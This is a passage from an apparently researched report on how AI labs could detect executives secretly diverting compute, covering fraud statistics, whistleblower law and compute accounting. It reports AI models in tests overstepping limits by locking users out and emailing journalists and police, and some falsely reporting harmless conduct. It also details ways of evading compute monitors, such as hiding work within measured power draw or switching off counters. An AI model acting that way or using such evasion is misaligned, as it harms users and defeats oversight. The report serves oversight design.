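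Auditors had access and a duty to look, but they could lose a client by exposing it. Half of those who revealed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14% to 15% of auditors who were in place during a fraud that someone else revealed. Some of the auditors who lost clients may have resigned. Auditors' share of detections rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, when a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Their incentives and duties evidently affected how much fraud they found, or at least how much they reported.

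Money seems to affect employees in the same way. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the government can receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Such rewards matter most in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in all other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for other industry characteristics, although fraud may still be easier for health care staff to see for reasons they did not adjust for.

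The successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. They needed a strong inducement to come forward. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. Several said they would not come forward again.

A lab's employees could not count on a reward of this kind. If an executive trains a secret model on chips that the lab pays for, the lab is the victim, and the government may have lost nothing. The lab's board could offer its own rewards, but only 14% of the organisations in the survey of examiners did so. Those organisations discovered fraud sooner, after 8 months instead of 12, but their median loss was only 7% lower.

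### Estimating how many frauds nobody discovers

All of these studies begin with known frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many remain hidden, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen had audited about a fifth of all large US public companies. When it collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and the companies' own directors all had reason to look for fraud at those companies.

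The share of companies at which someone exposes a fraud equals the share that commit fraud, *f*, multiplied by the chance that a fraud comes to light, *d*. Researchers can observe this product but not *f* or *d* separately. To separate the two, researchers need a second group of companies in which *f* is the same and *d* is known.

Former Andersen clients served as that group. This assumes that they were as likely to commit fraud as other companies before the collapse, and that the extra scrutiny afterward exposed all of their existing frauds, so that *d* was 1 for them. The rate of exposed fraud is then *f* × *d* at other companies and *f* at former Andersen clients. Dividing the first rate by the second gives *d*, the chance of detection in normal times.

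Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody committing those frauds could have foreseen the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred them. The sample had 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. The researchers made four estimates, each based on a different sign of fraud. The numbers of companies in the table are calculated from the totals and ratios they report.

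| Sign of fraud | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrections to accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholders' lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

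Their best estimate is that 0.33 of frauds come out, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines the first two rows, because a new auditor is more likely to find false accounts than, say, a secret agreement to fix prices. On this estimate, about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

The second assumption is almost certainly too strong. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm, and some frauds must have gone undetected despite the new scrutiny. If only 80% of frauds were exposed, the true chance of detection would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. Scrutiny of other companies also rose after Enron, so frauds in the comparison group were probably easier to catch than usual. Both errors make the estimate too high, which is why Dyck, Morse and Zingales treat it as an upper limit.

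An error in the first assumption would have the opposite effect. If Andersen's clients had been twice as likely to commit fraud, the true chance of detection would be about 0.67. The researchers tested for this with eight measures from 1998 to 2000, including statistical scores designed to flag suspicious accounts, and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the comparison for frauds discovered from 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. These checks make it unlikely that Andersen had more dishonest clients, but the small counts in the first row make any single estimate uncertain.

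If a third of cases were detected, the five cases of computer misuse described earlier would imply about ten others that never became known. This is only an illustration, and the detection rate for hidden compute use could be well below a third. Auditors, short sellers and journalists all examine the accounts that listed companies publish, but few people outside a lab can see its compute records.

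In the Andersen episode, exposures of existing frauds roughly tripled once new people with a strong reason to look examined the same companies. To detect diversion in a similar way, a lab could regularly give its compute records to a reviewer who had not approved them before. The effect would probably be smaller than in 2002, because an executive who knew a new reviewer was coming could prepare.

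### How far the comparison with compute holds

Fraud examiners would class diverting compute as misuse of non-cash assets. Theft or misuse of such assets occurred in 23% of the cases in the 2026 survey, with a median duration of 12 months. But the survey's definition of fraud requires personal enrichment, so it might not cover an executive who secretly used a lab's models to gain political influence. Several of the usual signs of fraud would also be absent in such a case.

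The most important of these is missing money. The accountant with the imaginary employee was caught when her supervisor, who owned the client company, was preparing to buy a house and found cash missing from the company's account. Customers notice wrong balances, and suppliers notice unpaid bills. If an executive uses chips that would otherwise have sat idle, no customer loses anything and no balance is wrong.

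Accounting fraud also tends to get harder to hide as it grows, since each year's false profits have to be covered by larger ones. In the 2009 study of large companies, most of the frauds that companies revealed through their own governance came out during a change of management or a financial crisis. A secret training run doesn't need larger ones to hide it. Once it ends, the chips return to normal work, and the remaining evidence is a set of job records and a file of model parameters that someone can copy elsewhere. A change of management might still help expose the run if the new leaders ask why the chips were reserved.

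Spending habits would be of little use as a warning sign of compute diversion, because an executive who diverts compute receives a model or the work of AI agents rather than money. In workplace fraud generally, ACFE found that 39% of fraudsters lived beyond their means and 29% had financial difficulties. Some other warning signs could apply, such as an unwillingness to share duties, which examiners saw in 12% of fraudsters. But the survey did not measure how many honest people behave that way, and examiners made these judgments after they knew who was guilty. Honest leaders of confidential AI projects also limit who works on them.

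Speed is probably the biggest difference. Even surveillance, the fastest method in the survey, had a median of 6 months, twice as long as the 90-day training run described earlier. A rough calculation shows how badly ordinary rates of detection would serve a lab. Suppose that a culprit runs the same risk of discovery every month. If the median time to detection is *m*, the share of frauds discovered by time *t* is

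1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

With the overall median of 12 months, this formula predicts that 29% of frauds are discovered within six months and that 3% last more than five years. The survey's figures are 33% and 5%, so the assumption fits fairly well. For executives, with a median of 23 months, the formula gives a 9% chance of discovery within 90 days. For a burst of AI agents lasting 88 hours, like OpenAI's mathematics project, the chance of discovery before it ends is about 0.4%. These percentages cover only frauds that were eventually discovered. If two thirds are never discovered, the chances drop to about 3% and 0.1%.

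A lab can discover fraud faster than this, because its scheduler records a job as soon as it starts, while an ordinary company may wait weeks for an invoice or a bank statement. But to have an even chance of discovering the 90-day run before it finished, the lab would need to cut the median time to discover fraud by executives from 23 months to three. For the 88-hour burst, it would need to cut that time to less than four days.

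## Tips from employees, suppliers and AI systems

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the 2026 survey of examiners. But a tip can expose hidden compute use only if someone notices something odd, suspects wrongdoing, decides to speak and chooses a recipient, and the recipient acts. An executive can interfere at each step.

Suppose an engineer who maintains a lab's cluster sees that a job described as "evaluation" has held 1,000 accelerators for three weeks, which is a long time for an evaluation. But a vice-president has approved the job, and the engineer doesn't know what it is for.

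### Who could notice

ACFE found that employees supplied 55% of tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous (the categories overlap). A lab should not count on its customers, because they lose nothing when an executive uses idle chips. That leaves staff and suppliers, who see different parts of the operation.

| Possible witness | What they might see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
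| Cluster engineers | A job that runs far longer than its description suggests, or an account exempt from logging | A confidential project |
| Capacity planners | A standing reservation that appears in no team's plans | Spare chips in case others fail |
| Finance staff | A bill for rented chips that no team seems to be using | A new contract that has yet to start |
| Security staff | A copy of a model's parameters on an unfamiliar server | A backup or a safety test |
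| Data-centre operators | Full power draw from machines that the lab lists as idle | Testing before the lab takes them over |
| Chip suppliers | A late change of buyer or delivery address | A swap between two sites |

Redirected chips, form (a), are most visible to the people in the last two rows and to finance staff. The Nvidia employee who recorded the transfer of Tesla's chips was one such witness. Engineers and planners are more likely to notice a hidden training run. Hidden inference may go unnoticed if it uses a model that already serves thousands of researchers, since a few more requests would look like everyone else's.

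An executive can give an innocent explanation for every oddity in the table. The engineer in the example might ask the vice-president about the job and be told that it is a sensitive safety test. This could well be true, but the engineer cannot tell without an approved compute budget to check it against, and most people would reasonably go back to work.

An executive who is diverting compute can divide up the knowledge, so that a planner knows about the chip reservation and the security team knows about the copied model, but neither hears from the other. A lab could counter this by telling staff which facts to report even when there is an explanation for them, such as any reservation of more than 500 chips that lasts over a week and has no project number. Staff would then be reporting a fact about a job, which takes much less courage than accusing a superior.

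### Why people who suspect something stay silent

People who report their employers often suffer for it, as Dyck, Morse and Zingales found in their study of large companies. Employees who own shares have a further reason to keep quiet. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal studied stock options in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016). These options let employees buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, so they gain if the share price rises. The study found that companies granted ordinary employees more options while misreporting their accounts, and that the misreporting companies that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

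This is a correlation, and a company with inflated accounts may grant options for other reasons, such as a shortage of cash. But the mechanism is plausible and should be stronger at AI labs, where equity can make up much of an employee's wealth. An engineer who reports that the chief executive has been training a secret model could reduce the value of their own shares and those of every colleague.

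OpenAI once explicitly tied employees' equity to their silence. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and put nearly $2 million of vested equity (shares he had already earned) at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. A month later, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders objected that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports, and published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024.

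Departing staff are therefore in a better position than they were in early 2024, but current staff can still lose their jobs and their unvested equity. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that everyone who still works there can take a warning from how hard retaliation is to prove. In October, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that a further round of firings at OpenAI exposed the risks of self-policing.

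Money may not overcome this reluctance. The survey of examiners provides only weak evidence that rewards help, and larger organisations were about three times as likely to offer them as small ones, so size may explain some of the apparent benefit. A reward would also have to be large to matter to a lab's staff. If a board offered 15% to 30% of the value of the diverted compute, the rates that US law uses for frauds against the government, the reward for the 90-day training run, worth $4.3 million, would be between $645,000 and $1.3 million. That is less than Kokotajlo stood to lose.

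### Hotlines, training and the choice of recipient

Many people who suspect fraud never use a formal channel. When whistleblowers in ACFE's survey went directly to a person, 32% went first to their own supervisor, and no more than 15% went first to any other kind of recipient, including the board or its audit committee. Three quarters of the people who received SEC awards for reporting fraud had first raised the matter inside their company, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal to frontier labs.

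Reporting to a supervisor makes sense when an engineer suspects a colleague. But if the suspect is the chief executive, the supervisor, the human resources department and the lab's lawyers all work for the suspect, and they may pass the engineer's report up the hierarchy to the chief executive.

Organisations that discovered a fraud alerted management in 64% of cases and the board of directors in only 25%. That may be sensible when a clerk has padded an expense claim, but if an executive is diverting compute, the lab would have to send the report to independent directors before management.

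A hotline can help if it leads to someone outside the hierarchy. Among tips made through formal channels, only 23% came by telephone, compared with 46% by web form and 34% by email. At organisations with a hotline, frauds had a median duration of about a year and a median loss of $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at those without. Size may explain part of these differences, since about 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones.

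Training staff to recognise fraud goes with better results as well. Organisations with both training and a hotline had a median loss of $85,000, while those with neither lost $175,000. But one of the survey's claims for training is too strong. ACFE states that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of the employees who did so had received training and 29% had not. This overlooks how common training is. About 67% of the organisations trained their employees, so even if training had no effect, about 67% of the tips should have come from trained staff. Adjusting for this gives

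(71 ÷ 67) ÷ (29 ÷ 33) ≈ 1.2,

or about 20% more tips where staff had training. That is still worth having, since a short course on what hidden compute use looks like would cost a lab very little.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) draws on records from a large provider of such systems and reports that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This suggests that directors should worry more when a reporting system receives few complaints than when it receives many. The reports may let managers fix problems early, or perhaps staff report more at companies where they trust the managers, and such companies get into less trouble anyway. In either case, a board that has never received a question about compute should not take this as proof that nothing is wrong.

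Anonymity protects people less in a lab than in a large bank. If only six people know about a compute reservation, an anonymous report about it must have come from one of them. The lab can make the sender harder to identify by giving more staff access to basic facts about large jobs, so that any of several hundred people could have sent the report.

### California's law

California has the most specific law in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It forbids them from punishing certain employees who report a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological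 or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control.

Hidden compute use would seldom meet the definition. An executive who secretly directs thousands of agents to break into a rival's computers provides a kind of human oversight, so the attack may fall outside the definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* makes the same point about any cyberattack, murder or theft that a person directs a model to commit, whatever its scale. Using agents to plan a political campaign would also fall outside the definition.

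The protection for reporting catastrophic risks also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Courts might read this to include anyone in information security, or only part of a safety team. A capacity planner or an accountant would probably not qualify on either reading, and contractors do not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

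Reporting breaches of SB 53 itself is a more promising route, because California's general whistleblower law lets any employee do so. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, and how it protects unreleased models from unauthorised modification or transfer, including by insiders. If an executive secretly fine-tunes one of these models in a way the framework forbids, an employee who reports it should be protected.

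This route works better against someone who fine-tunes a copy of the lab's best model than against someone who trains a small model from scratch. The fine-tuned copy would count as a frontier model, because the law adds the compute of the original training run to that of any later changes. The small model would not, because the 90-day run described earlier uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP, only 3% of the threshold. The route also depends heavily on the lab's framework. If the framework lets the chief executive authorise any modification, that includes the chief executive's own. A lab could close this gap by promising in the framework to give the board a list of everyone who has modified or copied a frontier model.

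An employee might instead argue that diversion is theft or fraud, which the general law would also cover. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law, but even that is harder to judge if an executive claims the secret project was for the lab's benefit.

SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director it accuses. However, the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law does not stop a lab from putting an executive who could be accused in charge of the channel, or from trying to identify who sent a report. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, though an employee who sues can also win damages and a court order.

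A quarterly schedule is too slow to stop the 90-day run in the example. If the engineer reports the job after three weeks, directors might not see the report for another three months, after the run has finished. To stop such a run, a lab would have to send any accusation against an executive to independent directors within a day or two.

### The proposed federal law and EU protection

No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues proposed one, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. The Grassley bill was still a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues called it the strongest of these proposals.

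The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It would cover reports of a violation of federal law connected with AI, or of a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill would also cover reports of a security lapse that might allow someone to acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means".

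The bill does not mention compute or the misuse of a company's resources, so whether it covers a hidden project depends on what the project involves. An executive who copies the lab's best model to a private server has arguably exploited a security lapse, and the engineer who reports it should have protection. Someone who reports a secret training run that stays on the lab's cluster would need to show a specific danger to the public, which is difficult without knowing what the model is for.

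In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) urge Congress to remove the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They object that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, while the employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one. They also want the law to protect outside evaluators, who are employed by organisations that work with a lab and not by the lab itself. A technician at a rented data centre is in a similar position. Their suggested wording would protect anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or to safety information about it. This might cover some technicians, but a power reading is not obviously safety information.

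Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement, compensation and twice the lost pay. The bill offers no reward for reporting and does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues warn that the case law on unvested shares is unsettled, which leaves senior staff especially exposed. They propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise.

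The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider range of people. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, directors and people who work for suppliers, so it could protect a data-centre technician. It also covers relatives. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with California's law because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. Under some conditions, the directive protects people who go to the press. But it applies only to breaches of EU law in certain fields. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act itself, but the act mainly regulates AI that companies sell or put into service and largely exempts research before release. A model that an executive trains in secret and never releases would probably fall outside the act.

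### What labs' own policies cover

Hidden compute use can be legal, so a lab's internal rules may protect employees who report it where the law does not. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which took effect in January, asks staff to report anything that might violate the law or company policy, or create a serious risk to health or safety. It allows anonymous reports and prohibits retaliation. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, called it the most comprehensive policy of its kind at any frontier lab.

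The words "company policy" make this broader than any of the laws. If OpenAI had a rule that every large job must have an accurate description, an engineer could report a false description without arguing that it endangers the public. At a lab without such a rule, the engineer would have little policy to cite. The simplest improvement is therefore to add a sentence to the lab's code of conduct saying that nobody, including the chief executive, may use compute for a purpose hidden from the board.

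Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), though the company listed three internal channels for safety concerns. Transformer reports that Anthropic has since disclosed its policy. Publication helps because staff and outside experts can check who receives a complaint about the chief executive. But a policy is only a promise by the employer, and the executive under suspicion may have the power to rewrite it. An employee who relies on the policy alone has a weaker claim than one protected by statute.

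### Fewer human witnesses

Tips require witnesses, and AI agents are taking over work that used to supply them. Suppose that each person who sees part of a hidden project has a 5% chance of making a report that reaches someone able to act. If *n* people see it and decide independently, the chance of at least one such report is

1 − 0.95^*n*.

If each witness independently had a 5% chance of reporting a diversion, the chance of at least one report would be 64% with 20 witnesses, 23% with five and 10% with two. The 5% is an assumption, and people do not decide independently. Each may wait for another to speak, or all may report to the same unhelpful manager. Still, having fewer witnesses clearly makes a report less likely. If agents write the training code, prepare the data and watch for failures, an executive might need only one or two human helpers.

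Forethought describes how a lab might lose its potential whistleblowers without anyone plotting to remove them. In this scenario, a leading lab builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some of the remaining engineers also ask for ethical limits, but management persuades the lab that these would reduce productivity. The system will therefore carry out instructions that a human engineer might have refused or reported.

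A lab could deliberately keep some human witnesses by requiring two people from different departments to know the purpose of every large job, even if agents do all the work. This would take little effort and would increase the number of people an executive has to persuade or deceive.

### AI systems as reporters

AI agents could also report diversion themselves. If a leader asks an agent to disable a log or train a model under a false description, the agent has direct evidence and no salary or shares to lose. Lab staff could train it to refuse, to alert an independent party, or both. Forethought recommends rules that would make AI research systems refuse to help anyone circumvent security or give a model secret loyalties. But if the agent only refuses, the board won't learn of the request, and the leader can try again with another model.

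Some models have reported wrongdoing in tests without anyone asking them to. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests of Claude Opus 4 in which researchers gave the model command-line access, told it to take initiative and showed it serious misconduct by its users. The model often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. In one example it found evidence of falsified safety data from a drug trial and wrote to the US drug regulator.

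*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on staged misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. They rose substantially when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when the model had a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. These results are discouraging for detecting compute diversion, because an agent running a training job has a complex task, many tools and a detailed procedure, and an executive who is diverting compute can leave any encouragement to act morally out of the instructions.

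The wrongdoing would also be much less obvious than in most such tests. Falsified drug data is plainly wrong, but a request to train a model on 1,000 chips is routine at a lab. The agent would need to know what the board had approved to recognise diversion.

Models also report harmless conduct. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test others, and tried it on 14 frontier models with 111 scenarios. Some models attempted to report organisations for explicitly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets. Even a low rate of such errors would overwhelm a small team of investigators. If a lab's agents carried out 100,000 tasks a day and made one false report per 10,000 tasks, they would produce 900 false reports during the 90-day run. If the run led to three genuine reports, one report in 301 would be genuine. Investigators could reduce the load by grouping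 reports about the same job, or by accepting only a few specific kinds, such as a request to turn off logging.

Another objection is that an agent that emails a journalist may reveal trade secrets, personal data or dangerous technical details, and nobody can take the message back. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic accepted in principle that a model might report severe human misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else. But it asked Claude to rule this out for now, because the model's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

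These reasons count against reports that a model sends to outsiders on its own initiative. They apply much less to a channel that the board sets up in advance, through which an agent may send a short, fixed set of facts to named directors. The directors are already entitled to the information, so no secret leaves the company, and a false report wastes some time but does not make an accusation public.

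The hardest objection to answer is that the executive may choose the model's instructions. An executive who can fine-tune a copy of the lab's best model to stop it from refusing requests can train away its tendency to report in the same run, then send all later work to that copy. Using ten thousand agents would be no safeguard in that case, because copies of one model tend to make the same judgement. The unaltered model's one good opportunity to raise the alarm is when someone first asks it to help make the altered copy. The executive can remove that opportunity by doing that part by hand or with an outside model.

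## Accounting for every chip-hour

Working chips draw power, give off heat and exchange data. A lab can measure all three, so it can look for diversion without waiting for someone to report it. If the electricity meters on a row of servers show that 1,000 accelerators ran all weekend, and the scheduler lists no job for them, someone has to explain the difference. Comparing the two records is a form of account reconciliation, one of the faster methods in the 2026 survey of fraud examiners.

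Researchers call this practice compute accounting, but they use the term in two ways. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) uses it to mean estimating how much compute a cloud customer has consumed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) also includes comparing that amount with the uses the owner has declared. A lab's board needs the comparison, because a total alone would not reveal hidden use.

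### From purchase orders to job records

The books have two parts, one for chips and one for hours. The first should balance like this:

chips bought = chips installed + chips in storage + chips not yet delivered + chips returned, sold or scrapped.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors could check such a balance to catch smugglers. The inspectors would trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse receipts, then compare the serial numbers in the building with the inventory. A lab could do this more cheaply in its own data centres. For rented chips, it could compare the capacity in the contract with the capacity its scheduler controls.

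The sample should come from the supplier's list of deliveries. An executive who had redirected a shipment would simply leave those chips out of the lab's own register. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar check on countries, using several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server builders. If 1% of the chips on a supplier's list are missing, a random sample of *n* chips will include at least one of them with probability

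1 − 0.99^*n*.

If 1% of a large fleet's chips are missing, a random sample of 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1,000 chips are missing from a fleet of 1.7 million, roughly OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, the same chance requires a sample of about 5,100.

Inspectors should not rely on labels. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro smuggled chips to China. The scheme allegedly used dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already left. A stronger check is to switch the chip on and have it prove its identity with the secret cryptographic key inside it.

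The second part of the books starts from a ceiling, since nobody can use more chip-hours than the number of installed chips multiplied by the hours in the month. For a cluster of 100,000 chips and a month of 30 days, the ceiling is 72 million. Meters that do not depend on the scheduler then show how many of those hours the chips were busy, and the lab subtracts the hours in its job records:

unexplained chip-hours = metered busy chip-hours − logged chip-hours.

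If the meters show 61 million busy chip-hours and the job records account for 60.28 million, the remaining 0.72 million are unexplained, which is as much as 1,000 chips would use in a month.

Monthly totals can mislead, though. Suppose a researcher reserves 500 chips for two days and uses them for only one. The log shows 24,000 chip-hours and the meters show 12,000, so the unused 12,000 could offset 12,000 hidden chip-hours elsewhere in the monthly total. The lab should compare the two records for each chip and each hour, add up only the hours in which a chip was busy without a job, and list reserved but unused time in a separate column.

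### Three places to hide work

No meter in the lab's data centres can measure chips that never enter the inventory. This is form (a), redirected chips, and only the first part of the books can reveal it. When 12,000 chips meant for Tesla went to X, the public learned of it from internal Nvidia documents that CNBC had obtained. Similarly, Avellar and Grunewald recount that early inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied heavily on visits to particular facilities, which contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

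An executive could also use installed chips that the lab's records list as idle or broken. The scheduler has no job for them, but their servers draw power, so the second part of the books can expose this. The lab can also check whether the number of chips listed as broken is plausible. One supercomputing centre in the United States replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year. If each failed chip were out of use for a month, about 40 would be out of use at any time. A thousand chips still listed as broken after 90 days should therefore attract attention.

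Idle chips are easier to explain because labs keep spares, but some definitions of "idle" include chips that are doing a little work. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026), which concerns university research, counts a machine as idle if its chips stay below 5% utilisation for 30 minutes. Someone who ran 3,000 spare chips at 4% would stay under that limit and have the equivalent of 120 fully used chips. This would be a poor way to train a model because the chips would be unused most of the time, but it could support a few AI agents.

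This method cannot detect diverted compute that is logged under an approved job. An executive might add 1,000 chips to an approved run that needs 20,000, or give a secret run an innocent label. In either case, the log lists a job for every chip the meters show as busy, so no chip-hours are left unexplained. Checking whether a job matches its description requires other evidence.

Even so, good accounts would make diversion riskier by pushing insiders towards falsifying job records. Unlike the use of chips that are missing from the books, a false record involves a date, an account name and usually an approver, and it uses up part of somebody's budget.

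### What the meters can measure

Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways of estimating how much compute a customer has used. The theoretical estimate is the chips' peak speed multiplied by the time the customer had them and an assumed utilisation rate. It is easy to make because it needs only billing data, but it is mainly useful as an upper limit, since it counts idle chips as if they had been working. The empirical estimate uses measurements from the hardware, such as how busy each chip's processor was.

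| Source of data | What it measures | Main weakness | How an executive might interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation and billing records | Who had which chips, and for how long | Include time when the chips did nothing | Have staff change internal records |
| Counters on the chips | How busy the processor and memory are | Count repeated work as well as new work | Change or switch off the software that collects the readings |
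| Electricity meters | Energy use of a server, rack or building | The same energy can pay for different amounts of work | Move servers to an unmetered supply |
| Network equipment | Which machines exchange data, and when | Some inference needs little traffic between machines | Exempt part of the network from monitoring |

The last column changes the most when the suspect runs the lab. Heim and colleagues judge that a cloud customer would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the technical records behind a bill, so the cloud company's invoices can serve as an independent record of how much rented chips were used. But if the lab owns the data centre, the executive under suspicion employs the people who keep the records.

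Electricity meters are the most promising option for an owned data centre because they need no software on the chips. But a single meter for the whole site would be too coarse. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts spread over 1.7 million H100-equivalents is roughly 1.1 kilowatts each, so a hidden run on 1,000 chips would draw about 1 megawatt in a cluster that draws more than 100 megawatts. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. An ordinary daily cycle can therefore be as large as the hidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the power supply to each server instead, with the meters protected by tamper-evident seals and cameras.

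Power readings show whether a chip is busy much more reliably than how much arithmetic it has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy that different calculations used on an Nvidia A100, an older accelerator, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and where the chip stores them. A cheat can run the declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

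In their tests, this trick hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest operator might have used. In the worst case, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. More information about the declared work and narrower assumptions about the hidden work reduced the figure to 5.9%, but this required knowing the chip's clock speed, which no inspector can yet check independently.

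These results are discouraging for finding hidden work on a chip that is also doing approved work, but they matter less for chips that are supposed to be idle. The idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing, while a fully loaded one can draw around 400. In a separate test on a newer chip, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a current probe clamped to the supply and reliably distinguished hidden training from both idling and declared inference. Both experiments used individual chips, and measurements will be noisier in a data centre with shared cooling and power supplies.

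Counters on the chips give more detail, and would be even more useful if nobody at the lab could alter their readings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could issue verifiable reports of the compute they had used. Such chips would have to resist physical tampering as well as hacking. Kimpson and colleagues say that the protected circuits and monitoring software this requires do not exist yet. Until they do, a board could hire a contractor to install and read the electricity meters, then check those readings against the counters and treat any discrepancy as suspicious in itself.

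### How much waste is normal

Large clusters waste a lot of chip time, and an investigator has to know how much before treating a discrepancy as a sign of diversion. Most published figures come from clusters much smaller than a frontier lab's.

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) examined 7,399 jobs on a GPU cluster and found that 2.82% of all reserved GPU time went to jobs that never used their GPUs. Most of that time was in jobs lasting more than eight hours. The cause could be innocent, such as a researcher requesting GPUs by mistake. If the same share held in the earlier example, 1.7 million of the 60.28 million logged chip-hours would be idle. If the lab compared only totals, these idle hours would more than cancel out the 0.72 million hidden ones.

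Failed jobs are less of a problem than their number suggests. On a cluster used to develop language models, *SAKURAONE* (2026) found that 16.9% of jobs failed but used only 0.3% of the GPU time, presumably because most failed early. Large jobs, which ran on 17 to 32 machines, had a median utilisation of 98.4% and spent only 1.1% of their time below 20%, while small jobs spent most of their time below 20%.

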